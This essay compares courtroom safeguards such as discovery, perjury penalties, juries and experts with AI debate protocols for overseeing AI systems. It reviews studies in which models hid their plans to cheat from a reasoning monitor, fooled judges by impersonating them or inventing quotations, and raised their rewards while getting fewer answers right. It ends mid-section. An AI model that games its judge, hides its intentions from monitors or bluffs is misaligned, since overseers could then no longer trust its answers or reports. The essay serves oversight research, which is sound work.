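An essay in Inquest by a former public defender reports that Brady violations, in which prosecutors withhold evidence favorable to the defense, helped to convict 1,056 of about 2,400 people exonerated in the United States between 1989 and 2019, or 44%. This doesn't tell us how often prosecutors withhold evidence in general, because finding a hidden document often leads to an exoneration.

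Some states now require prosecutors to open nearly their whole file to the defence. North Carolina was the first to do so by law, in 2004, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Pursuing Discovery in Criminal Cases*. In *Two Models of Pre-Plea Discovery in Criminal Cases*, Turner and Redlich (2016) compared North Carolina with neighbouring Virginia, where prosecutors could withhold witness statements and police reports. They surveyed 637 prosecutors and defence lawyers about what the defence received before a guilty plea, which is how most American criminal cases end. The table gives the percentage who said prosecutors always disclosed each item.

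| Evidence | Virginia prosecutors | North Carolina prosecutors | Virginia defence lawyers | North Carolina defence lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness statements | 34.7% | 98.6% | 10.8% | 61.7% |
| Police reports | 44.4% | 98.6% | 28.0% | 89.4% |
| Names of witnesses | 27.1% | 84.5% | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| Witnesses' criminal records | 42.9% | 25.7% | 10.8% | 8.5% |

The open-file law is clearly associated with more disclosure of most kinds of evidence. But the two groups of North Carolina lawyers disagree so much about the disclosure of witness statements that the figures can't all be accurate, and only a minority of the lawyers invited took part. The law also made less difference to the disclosure of the most important evidence. Prosecutors in the two states reported disclosing evidence of innocence at similar rates, and those in North Carolina were less likely to disclose material that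 could discredit their witnesses.

When prosecutors open their file to the defence, the defence sees only what somebody put in it. About a quarter of North Carolina's defence lawyers named incomplete files as a major disadvantage of the system, and several lawyers blamed police officers who had not passed everything on. A few Virginia prosecutors feared that officers would write less down if the defence could read their notes. An AI debate protocol should therefore automatically record what a debater has seen, rather than rely on the debater to compile the file.

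In 2017, Ben Grunwald found that open-file laws in North Carolina and Texas had not benefited defendants in charging, plea bargaining or sentencing. He suggested that defence lawyers might be too busy to use what they received. Braun, Wright and Turner tested this in *Defense Use of Digital Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2025), using download records from 64,413 felony cases in four Texas counties. Depending on the county, the defence lawyer opened none of the files in 4% to 27% of cases. Neglect is probably more common than these figures suggest, because a case counted as accessed if the lawyer tried to download a single file, whether or not they read it. Still, lawyers opened at least one file in most cases, so unopened files are unlikely to fully explain why Grunwald found no benefit.

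*Unintelligent Decision-Making* (2020) comes closer to testing accuracy, because the researchers knew who was guilty. Participants played guilty or innocent defendants in a hypothetical case, were given access to varying amounts of the evidence, and decided whether to accept a plea offer. Access changed how strong the evidence seemed, which affected their decisions. *The Truth about Trials*, an advocacy article by Oklahomans for Criminal Justice Reform, concludes from such research that access dissuades innocent people from pleading guilty, but the study it quotes found no direct effect of the amount of discovery on plea decisions.

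In surveys of civil discovery, such as one by the Federal Judicial Center in 2009, lawyers mostly report what it cost and whether they got enough information. No study of discovery in real courts seems to measure whether verdicts were correct. The best evidence on accuracy is still Block's laboratory experiment, but it tested the effect of having a clue to what the opponent was hiding, not the effect of a duty to provide such a clue.

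### Giving both debaters the same sources

In AI debate, the simplest form of discovery is to give both sides the same material, and many experiments already do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* instructed debaters to search their reference sources for material that countered the opponent's claims and, in the last round, for material that supported their own defence. These experiments don't show how much equal access helps, because nobody compared them with debates in which one side lacked a source.

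Debaters may also fail to use evidence they have. In the New York University debates, both debaters could read the whole story, but missing evidence was still a leading cause of wrong verdicts. An AI debater can at least read every file, which an overworked defence lawyer may not have time to do.

The judge may still see a slanted selection, as in the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues or the honest but selective arguments that Holland and colleagues describe. An opponent with the same sources can supply what was left out, but it has an incentive to do so only when that helps its own case.

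Sharing everything can also discourage debaters from searching. If Bob has to give Alice each useful document he finds, she can prepare a reply without searching for it herself, and he gains less from the search. American courts limit this problem by protecting lawyers' preparatory work, and Turner and Redlich note that North Carolina's open-file law keeps this protection. A debate protocol could similarly give both debaters every source but keep their notes private.

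A debater can also comply with a duty to disclose and still hide evidence by handing over far too much. Prison Legal News argues that digital evidence lets prosecutors do this, for example by giving the defence a full copy of a phone's contents with the important item buried in it. AI debaters can read faster than lawyers, but they can also produce far more text. Suppose Alice hands over 10,000 pages, one of which refutes her, and Bob's computing budget lets him read 500. If he has to choose pages at random, he has a 5% chance of finding that page.

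A protocol could borrow the English duty to disclose harmful documents and require Alice to mark the five pages most damaging to her case. If Bob found a much more damaging page that she had opened but not marked, he could show it to the judge and ask for an adverse inference. This works best when the damage is obvious, because otherwise Alice could say she hadn't understood the page, and the judge might be unable to tell whether that was true.

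### Giving notice of arguments

Courts also try to prevent surprises by making each side reveal parts of its case before trial. In American civil suits, for example, an expert witness usually has to provide a written report in advance so the other side can prepare questions.

Debate protocols differ in how much notice they give. In the basic version of the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice can't reply to Bob's criticism, but a longer version gives her a rebuttal. The researchers tested both versions with a judge they had weakened by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. Without a rebuttal, Bob learned to bluff this judge, often by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. With a rebuttal, the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers better, and Alice solved almost as many problems as she did under the ordinary judge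 without a rebuttal.

In preliminary tests, the rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge. Even with the weakened judge, Bob kept bluffing, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations as well as arguments. A right of reply therefore seems most useful when the judge can't check an unexpected objection for itself.

Other protocols deliberately limit advance notice of the other side's arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters speak simultaneously, so each side learns the other's arguments for a round only after giving its own.

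Committing first also protects against tailoring, in which a dishonest party learns what the other side can prove and invents a story to fit. One North Carolina defence lawyer told Turner and Redlich that clients occasionally did this with the prosecution's evidence. Prosecutors seemed less worried about it where open files were normal. About 25% of prosecutors in Virginia cited possible manipulation of the evidence by the defendant as a reason not to disclose more than the law required, compared with 2% in North Carolina. However, North Carolina's prosecutors already had to disclose almost everything, so they had less left to withhold.

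In AI debate, designers could arrange disclosure as follows:

1. Each debater submits its answer and main reasons, which the protocol keeps sealed.
2. The debaters exchange their sources.
3. Each may revise its case, and the judge sees both versions.

Suppose Bob says that a program is safe because it never receives an empty list. He then reads test records showing that it does, and says instead that it handles empty lists correctly. The judge can see that he changed his story after reading the evidence. But an honest debater should also change its mind in light of new evidence, so the judge has to check whether the evidence supports the new account rather than simply punish the change.

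### Reading the opponent's hidden reasoning

Some questions involve no outside documents for debaters to exchange. For the programming problems and puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used, debaters could disclose only what they thought about the solution.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kenton and colleagues hid this reasoning from both the judge and the opponent, so their experiment doesn't show what access would do, but it does suggest what an opponent might find. When they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, her reasoning sometimes revealed the plan early in training, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." An opponent who could show the judge a sentence like that would have little need to find the mathematical error.

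Such sentences might soon disappear if debaters lose because of them. Suppose Alice writes in her private reasoning that her program crashes on an empty list, and Bob wins by quoting her. Training then favours versions of Alice that fix the crash, but also versions that leave the program broken and don't write about it. Baker and colleagues (2025) observed the second result outside debate, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its reasoning and penalised plans to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped revealing its intention.

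AI debate doesn't need most legal privileges, but attorney-client privilege may be worth copying during training. It exists partly because clients would tell their lawyers less if the opponent could listen. Similarly, a debater's reasoning would be more likely to stay informative if designers kept it private in debates that earn a reward and read it only in separate test debates. The disadvantage is that a debater could no longer win by exposing what its opponent had privately admitted, so disclosure in the test debates would help researchers detect lies but wouldn't directly train debaters not to lie.

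### Inspecting the opponent's computations

A debater may also know something it never writes down. The original proposal for AI debate suggested letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. It argued that this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Bob might be certain from Alice's activations that she was lying but be unable to prove it to a judge who couldn't interpret them.

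Evan Hubinger developed a version of this idea in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Debaters would get transparency tools, software that helps interpret a network's internal workings, and could use them on copies of the opponent from any earlier point in the debate. A debater could win by presenting evidence that the other was being deceptive or planning something catastrophic. No published experiment appears to have given debaters such access.

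One of the two obstacles Hubinger saw is that a tool for detecting insincerity would flag a debater that was only arguing its assigned side. In the form of debate he considered, the second debater has to defend whichever answer the first did not choose, so it may argue for something it doesn't believe. Letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they choose the same one, would remove this problem.

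The other obstacle is teaching debaters to use the tools. They would have to learn how to inspect a network, what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and that finding it wins debates. To practise catching deception, they would need deceptive models, which the training is supposed to avoid producing. Researchers could train small models to deceive in known ways, but debaters that learned to recognise those deceptions might miss one that arose differently.

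The judge would also need a way to check what a debater claimed to have found, since otherwise Bob could invent evidence of deception. A protocol could let Bob name a tool and a passage, then have software run that tool on a copy of Alice. The judge would see the result without having to trust Bob, but would still need to know how often the tool gives the same result for an honest debater.

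## What do penalties for lying, juries and neutral experts add?

Proving that an opponent has lied helps a debater only if there is a penalty for lying. In court, prosecutors can charge lying witnesses with perjury, and jurors can stop believing them.

### What a lie costs in court and in debate

Under American federal law, a witness commits perjury by knowingly making a false statement under oath, if the statement matters to the case. The penalty is up to five years in prison. A true answer that misleads is not perjury, as the Supreme Court decided in *Bronston v. United States* in 1973. A lawyer had asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but he had also had one himself. The Court overturned his conviction, saying the lawyer should have noticed that the answer did not fit the question and asked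 again. A penalty for false statements in AI debate would likewise not cover a debater that misleads by selecting true ones.

Under an old maxim, "false in one thing, false in everything", jurors who catch a witness in a deliberate lie about something important may disregard all of that witness's testimony. American courts that still use the maxim generally don't require jurors to do so. Wigmore thought the maxim worthless. A witness who lies about an affair may still describe a car accident accurately.

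Michael and colleagues describe the original rule for AI debate as requiring a judge to vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie. Under this rule, a perfect debater would never lie if lies are easier to refute than the truth. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule from their experiment at New York University because their debaters were good but not perfect. An honest debater could misread the story being debated, and the judge could not always tell whether a debater had lied. The researchers also wanted to see what standards judges would develop on their own.

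Even without the rule, the judges usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie, which sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In 8% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, or about two cases, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. Some dishonest debaters convinced the judge that the honest side was lying, and at least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. Michael and colleagues expect a norm of punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve.

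Until then, a judge does better to treat an exposed falsehood as evidence than to make the debater lose automatically. Suppose opponents expose a falsehood in 40% of debates where a debater defends the wrong answer and in 5% where it defends the right one. An exposed falsehood should then count against the debater by 8 to 1. If everything else in the debate favours that debater by 20 to 1, the odds are still 2.5 to 1 that it is defending the right answer, but the automatic rule would make it lose.

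### How often must a protocol catch lies?

The automatic rule may still be worthwhile if it discourages lying. Suppose a debater wins 40% of the time when it argues honestly and 60% when it lies and nobody notices. If a caught lie loses the debate outright, and the protocol catches a lie with probability d, lying pays when

(1 − d) × 0.6 > 0.4, or d < 1/3.

The protocol therefore has to catch more than one lie in three. A debater with a weaker case is harder to deter. If the debater wins 10% of the time by being honest and 40% of the time with an unnoticed lie, the protocol has to catch more than three lies in four. Assigning sides makes this worse, because a debater who has to defend a wrong answer has little chance of winning honestly.

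False accusations also weaken deterrence. In the first example, if the protocol wrongly finds an honest debater guilty in 10% of debates, honesty wins only 36% of the time, and the protocol must catch more than 40% of lies to deter lying. If a successful accusation wins the debate, the opponent has a reason to make false ones, so failed accusations should be penalized too.

Designers can make the penalty for lying worse than losing the debate. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and a debater caught lying scores −1, catching one lie in eight is enough to cancel the benefit of lying in the first example. But if the protocol also penalizes honest debaters 5% of the time, it has to catch about one lie in six, and an honest debater's average reward falls from 0.40 to 0.33. Debaters could respond by avoiding any claim that might be mistaken, including claims the judge needs to hear.

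### Experts who know the answer

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested penalties for lying on 324 adults taking undergraduate classes. Participants answered a series of mathematics problems from a university entrance exam, with 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each. They earned 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Some worked alone. Others acted as jurors and heard from two experts, who were fellow participants chosen at random and shown the correct answer.

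One expert gained 50 cents for every juror who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other expert had the opposite incentive. Jurors knew that the experts were opponents but not which one gained from correct answers. In the basic version, each expert named an answer and could lie freely. Other versions added a penalty for every lie, a chance that the experimenter would check the statements and replace false ones, or an exchange of reasons.

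The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points. It compares the experts' truthfulness with the basic version and the jurors' accuracy with that of people working alone.

| Version | Experts telling the truth | Jurors answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Basic competition | – | +14 (not significant) |
| $1 penalty for lying | +41 | +51 |
| $5 penalty for lying | +45 | +50 |
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 | +56 |
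| 50% chance of a check | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, with a $1 penalty | +41 | +46 |
| Certain check | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Certain check, with a $1 penalty | +46 | +58 |
| Exchange of reasons | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

The $1 penalty worked better than the payoffs would predict. Each juror who switched from the right answer to the wrong one brought the expert arguing for the wrong answer an extra dollar, because a 50-cent loss became a 50-cent gain. With the typical eleven jurors, a lie could gain at most $11, so a $15 penalty always made honesty the better choice. With a $1 penalty, an expert who expected to mislead two or more jurors would still gain by lying. The experts may have disliked breaking an announced rule, or doubted that anyone would believe them. An AI debater trained only on its reward would not dislike breaking rules unless earlier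 training had taught it to.

The experimenter knew the answers and could punish every lie, which neither a court nor a debate judge can do. A more realistic version, with a 50% chance of a check and a $1 penalty, still improved accuracy by 46 points. But some of this improvement came from replacing false statements with true ones. That replacement alone would explain why the same checks without a penalty made jurors more accurate but did not clearly make experts more honest.

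The condition in which experts exchanged reasons most resembles AI debate. Each expert could give up to three reasons and answer the other's. One expert always told the truth and the other always lied, so jurors never heard them agree. Jurors still did much better than people working alone, presumably because they could check reasons they would not have thought of. Boudreau and McCubbins did not combine reasons with penalties, so their experiment doesn't show how much a penalty adds once the judge can examine the arguments.

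### When are five judges better than one?

A protocol can also guard against a judge's mistakes by using several judges. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently. The chance that at least three are right is

10(0.7³ × 0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

By the same arithmetic, if a trick leaves each judge right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. A jury therefore protects against errors that only some of its members make, but not against a trick that fools most of them.

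Suppose instead that the judges often make the same errors. In a simple model, all five give the same verdict in a proportion c of debates and judge independently in the rest, so the correlation between any two judges is c. With a correlation of 0.7, the majority is right about 74% of the time, and with 0.95 it is right about 71% of the time, barely more often than a single judge.

Many juries must be unanimous, as in American criminal trials. This rule greatly reduces false acceptances if errors are independent. If each of five judges accepts a wrong answer 30% of the time, all five accept it about once in 400 cases. But the rule also blocks most right answers if each judge accepts them 70% of the time, since all five then agree only 17% of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, requiring unanimity changes neither rate.

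### AI judges make the same mistakes

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how closely AI judges' errors match. They asked each model several times to choose the better of two answers, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary. On a test designed to mislead judges, the correlation between errors in these repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

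The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because it was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have reduced its accuracy to about 43%, but repeated voting changed it little. Kenton and colleagues' method of collecting eight votes from one judge therefore gives a finer-grained reward, but the votes aren't eight independent opinions.

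Mixing different models did not make their errors independent either. Yang and colleagues found that juries from several model families also did worse than independence predicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges that differed even more. Some were chatbots that reason before giving a verdict, while others were classifiers that only return a probability for each permitted answer. On the items where one classifier, Jev, was most confidently wrong, three chatbots repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For a second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

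These tasks involved scoring essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria, with a human rating as the "right" answer. Some apparent shared errors may therefore reflect odd human ratings. But the results are still discouraging for mixed juries, because when the classifier passed its uncertain cases to a chatbot, accuracy was at most 2.7 points above the best single judge, even with the most favourable threshold for passing cases on.

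### Voting and discussion after a debate

Carro and colleagues, who ran the speaking-order experiment described earlier, tested human and AI panels in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, released in October 2026. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

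Each of 507 people said which statement they believed and how confident they were, then judged one debate or consultancy. About half started with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Some people then discussed the debate in groups of two to four, while others discussed it with two AI models that defended opposite answers.

| Setting | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
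|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, then weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The improvements were statistically significant only for single judges after debate and for the two kinds of vote. The weighted vote gave more weight to more confident judges. Discussion added no reliable improvement.

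The single judges' gain of 16 points is large, but they began below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. The consultancy group began ten points higher, so comparing the groups' gains exaggerates debate's advantage. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be due to chance with about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other.

Voting also contributed less than it appears to in the table. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had judged alone or before a group discussion, rather than running separate voting sessions. After debate, these people were individually right 61.3% of the time, so most of the gain to 65.3% came from the debate, and voting added perhaps four points. Of the 72 groups, 45 were right under majority voting and 47 under weighted voting, so the apparent benefit of weighting comes from two groups.

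Judges' confidence was some indication of whether they were right. In the same sample, judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. Raising the threshold to 85% kept only 28% of the judgments and improved accuracy by one percentage point, so even very confident judges were wrong a quarter of the time.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did, probably because the models already knew many of the facts. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a decline that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 48%.

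For the AI panels, the researchers used prompts to give some judges true beliefs and others false ones. A majority of one held the true belief in half the panels and the false belief in the other half. Panels therefore started at about 50% accuracy and could improve only if the debate or discussion persuaded judges who held the false belief, which usually didn't happen. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy after the debate was 53.8% with majority voting and 55.3% with weighted voting, neither a significant gain. Increasing the panel to seven judges brought no significant improvement.

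Requiring the three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even among panels that began with a correct majority, accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. When agreement was optional, judges in the minority were still about three times as likely as those in the majority to change their answer.

When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority switched to the majority's view more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Mixing models and giving them different personas reversed this, so that minority judges switched more often when they were wrong.

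| Panel | Right minority judges who gave up the right answer | Wrong minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The panels of seven varied judges were right 61.3% of the time before the debate, 58.3% after it and 64.3% after discussion. The improvement from discussion is the one clear exception to the poor results for AI panels, but the whole procedure raised accuracy by only three percentage points.

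The prompts may explain part of the pattern. They instructed judges to answer from their assigned point of view but to change their minds for good reasons, so a judge that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction. Even so, there is little reason to make AI judges confer. Developers can collect the verdicts separately and ask a person when the judges disagree.

### Experts hired by one side

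Courts often rely on expert witnesses to explain questions that nobody on the jury understands. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call the expert's role a paradox because fact-finders need help with a subject they don't understand, yet must decide which expert to believe.

Experts may be unreliable even when they try to be objective. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence. The experts then scored each offender on two standard measures of reoffending risk.

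Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. Lawyers picking sympathetic experts can't explain the difference, because everyone read the same files and the researchers decided who worked for which side. In real cases lawyers do pick their experts, which presumably widens the gap.

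The experts seem to have been sincere. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that participants did not recognise the bias in themselves even after the researchers showed them how their scores compared. A penalty for lying would not reduce this bias, because the expert believes the score.

In AI debate, designers can remove this pressure by asking a fresh copy of the model to assess a disputed point without telling it which debater asked. But the copy will still share the debaters' blind spots.

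### Experts appointed by the court

American federal judges can appoint their own experts, whom both sides may question, but they rarely appoint one. Courts in continental Europe routinely appoint experts, and English civil courts can make the two sides share one.

A neutral expert has no side to favour, but relying on one may lead the fact-finder to put in less effort. *Optimal Resort to Court-Appointed Experts* models a judge and an expert who both care about the truth, though the expert also cares about reputation. The expert works less when the judge works more, so a judge can save effort by leaving the work to the expert. In the model, judges generally put in the wrong amount of effort and may appoint experts too often. The small OpenAI judge described earlier also checked less once it had a critic to rely on.

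Letting each side hire its own expert instead doesn't necessarily make fact-finders more discerning. According to *Expert Evidence*, a summary of research on jurors, hearing an opposing expert criticise flawed research seems to make people more sceptical of experts in general, but no better at telling good research from bad.

A neutral AI expert would have to be trained to be truthful, which is the problem debate is meant to solve, but narrow questions may not need such an expert. A program that runs code or checks a proof is neutral because its results don't depend on who asks. For broader questions, designers could let both debaters challenge the expert's report, as parties can in American courts. The judge would then have an independent opinion and hear any objections to it.

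### Narrowing the dispute

English civil courts can also tell the opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute, and why. The court then spends its time on the disputed points.

Boudreau and McCubbins found some evidence that agreement between opponents is informative. In their basic competition, jurors who heard two true statements were 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. Jurors seem to have assumed that opponents who agreed were both right, which was nearly always true because the two experts lied at the same time on only two occasions.

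*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented in July 2026, goes further and has AI systems settle the dispute together. It works as follows:

1. Two different models answer a question independently. The protocol continues only if they disagree.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the particular premise or step that causes the disagreement.
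3. Each reconsiders its confidence, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. They used two pairs of models, two weak judges and three sets of questions, for a total of twelve conditions. Judges were right 62.1% of the time on average with the collaborative protocol, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which each model had to defend its first answer. The collaborative protocol did better in ten of the twelve conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those.

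The advantage varied greatly between pairs of models, however. It averaged 21.3 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking but only 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Judges who read both models' separate arguments, with no interaction, were right 57.0% of the time. Judges were less accurate than this with debate and about five points more accurate with collaboration. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the collaborative protocol.

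The protocol also rarely left the judge with a key point of disagreement to check, because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases. The judge GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so nearly all of its mistakes were wrong answers on which the models had agreed. GPT-4o was especially easy to persuade, abandoning the right answer for the wrong one in 36% of its turns.

The study assumes that the models honestly seek the truth, and it did not use the protocol in training. Stronger judges also benefited less. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points with stronger ones, which may have learned from the conflict itself.

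A joint statement could come before an ordinary debate. Alice would list her main claims, and Bob would mark each one as accepted or disputed. In American civil suits, a party that unreasonably refuses to admit a fact may have to pay the opponent's cost of proving it. Designers could adapt this rule to discourage Bob from disputing everything. Bob would lose a little reward for each disputed claim that turned out to be true, and Alice would lose some for each that turned out to be false.

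The debaters would still be opponents, so their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between models instructed to cooperate. It would be weaker evidence if Alice and Bob were copies of one model, because they would often accept the same false claim and the judge would then have no reason to examine it.

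## Do the rules hold once debaters are trained against them?

Most of the experiments described so far tested rules on debaters that had never been trained against them. A rule that helps a judge at first may fail after debaters have been rewarded over thousands of rounds for getting past it.

Trial lawyers also learn what works, but slowly, because they face a different jury each time and seldom find out which argument decided the case. A debater in training faces the same judge every time and gets a score for each attempt. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how quickly a model trained this way can exploit its judge. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with no opponent, in twelve pairings of a model with a fixed judge. After 13 to 49 training steps, depending on the pairing, the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers had fallen by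 30%. Each step used 64 answers, so this took only about 800 to 3,200 attempts.

The wrong answers looked ordinary. One correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the best judge accepted it. Late in training, that judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted 76% to 99%. Judge rewards did not clearly improve accuracy on new problems. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

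Tricks also seem to carry over to new questions more easily than skills do. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they repeated some of their training on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest this happens because a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while each question takes different mathematics to solve.

### Training with a critic

The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

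For comparison, one version left out Bob, the critic. Another based rewards on the answer key instead of the judge's verdicts, which shows roughly how much the model could have learned from perfect verdicts.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the answer key. The two-point difference is small, and the study's estimate of a 99.87% chance that debate was better is too high. As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate treats several answers to the same question as independent evidence.

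After accuracy peaked, further training without a critic lowered it while the reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked on questions without an answer key. They therefore need a method that remains safe if they train for too long.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

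MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN count the right answers accepted and the wrong answers rejected, while FP and FN count the wrong answers accepted and the right answers rejected. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.61. If training then makes the answers more persuasive, and the judge accepts 68 right ones and 24 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.29. The reward rises because the judge now accepts 92 answers instead of 72, even though the model solves no more problems. In the study, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and remained stable for much longer with one.

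The tricks that Alice learned without a critic were crude. By 30% of the way through training, she pretended to be the judge or Bob in about 90% of her solutions. In one problem, nine letters arrive in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top letter on the pile. The secretary has typed the eighth letter by lunch, and Alice had to count the possible orders for typing the rest. She assumed that the ninth letter would always come next and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might already have typed the ninth letter, or might type older letters before it arrives. Alice's solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", although there was no Bob in that version. The judge accepted the solution. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

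The critic slowed training because half of each batch of debates went to training Bob, and the researchers had to cut the model's updates to a quarter of their size to keep training stable. But simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up the hacking, and making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

### The word limit

The critic, Bob, helped only because the researchers limited the length of his critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. According to the team's summary of the study, accuracy collapsed in these runs. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her reward no longer depends on whether she is right.

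The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. Bob's private reasoning had no word limit. All three limits prevented the collapse and led to similar accuracy, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

A hundred words can be enough to expose a mistake. In one debate, Alice based her answer on what she took to be the lowest possible value of a sum. Bob pointed out that no permitted numbers produce that value, and the judge checked this and rejected her solution. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and Kenton and colleagues think the limit sometimes kept Bob from saying enough. Similarly, in the physics debates described earlier, a limit of 250 characters left honest debaters no room to define their terms.

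Courts limit length too. In American federal appeals, each side's main written argument can usually be up to 13,000 words, and the Supreme Court normally hears each side for thirty minutes. Trial judges can also limit each side's time for witnesses. These limits mainly save time and keep the sides equal, and courts can extend them when a case needs it. The limit in the DeepMind study was nearly ninety times tighter than the one for appeals and was meant instead to stop Bob from exploiting a known bias. It applied only to critiques and rebuttals, so Alice's solution could be longer.

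A protocol could copy the courts' exception by giving Bob extra words to explain one named step. He would probably learn to ask for them every time, so using them would have to reduce his reward. A judge whose decisions depend less on length would be a better solution, because the limit could then be looser for everyone.

Instructions were much less effective than the limit. One version of Bob's prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward still depended on the judge rejecting them. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and he ended up behaving just like a critic told to argue against Alice. Telling the judge to ignore persuasive language did not stop Bob from winning through length either.

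In their summary, the researchers argue that Bob's honesty matters less than it may seem. Only Alice's first answer is used after training, so they want Bob to attack it as hard as possible, like a committed defence attorney, even if he lies. The comparison is imperfect because lawyers aren't allowed to lie to a court. Alice and Bob are also the same model, so learning to bluff as Bob could affect how the model behaves elsewhere, which the study didn't test.

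### A critic who objects to everything

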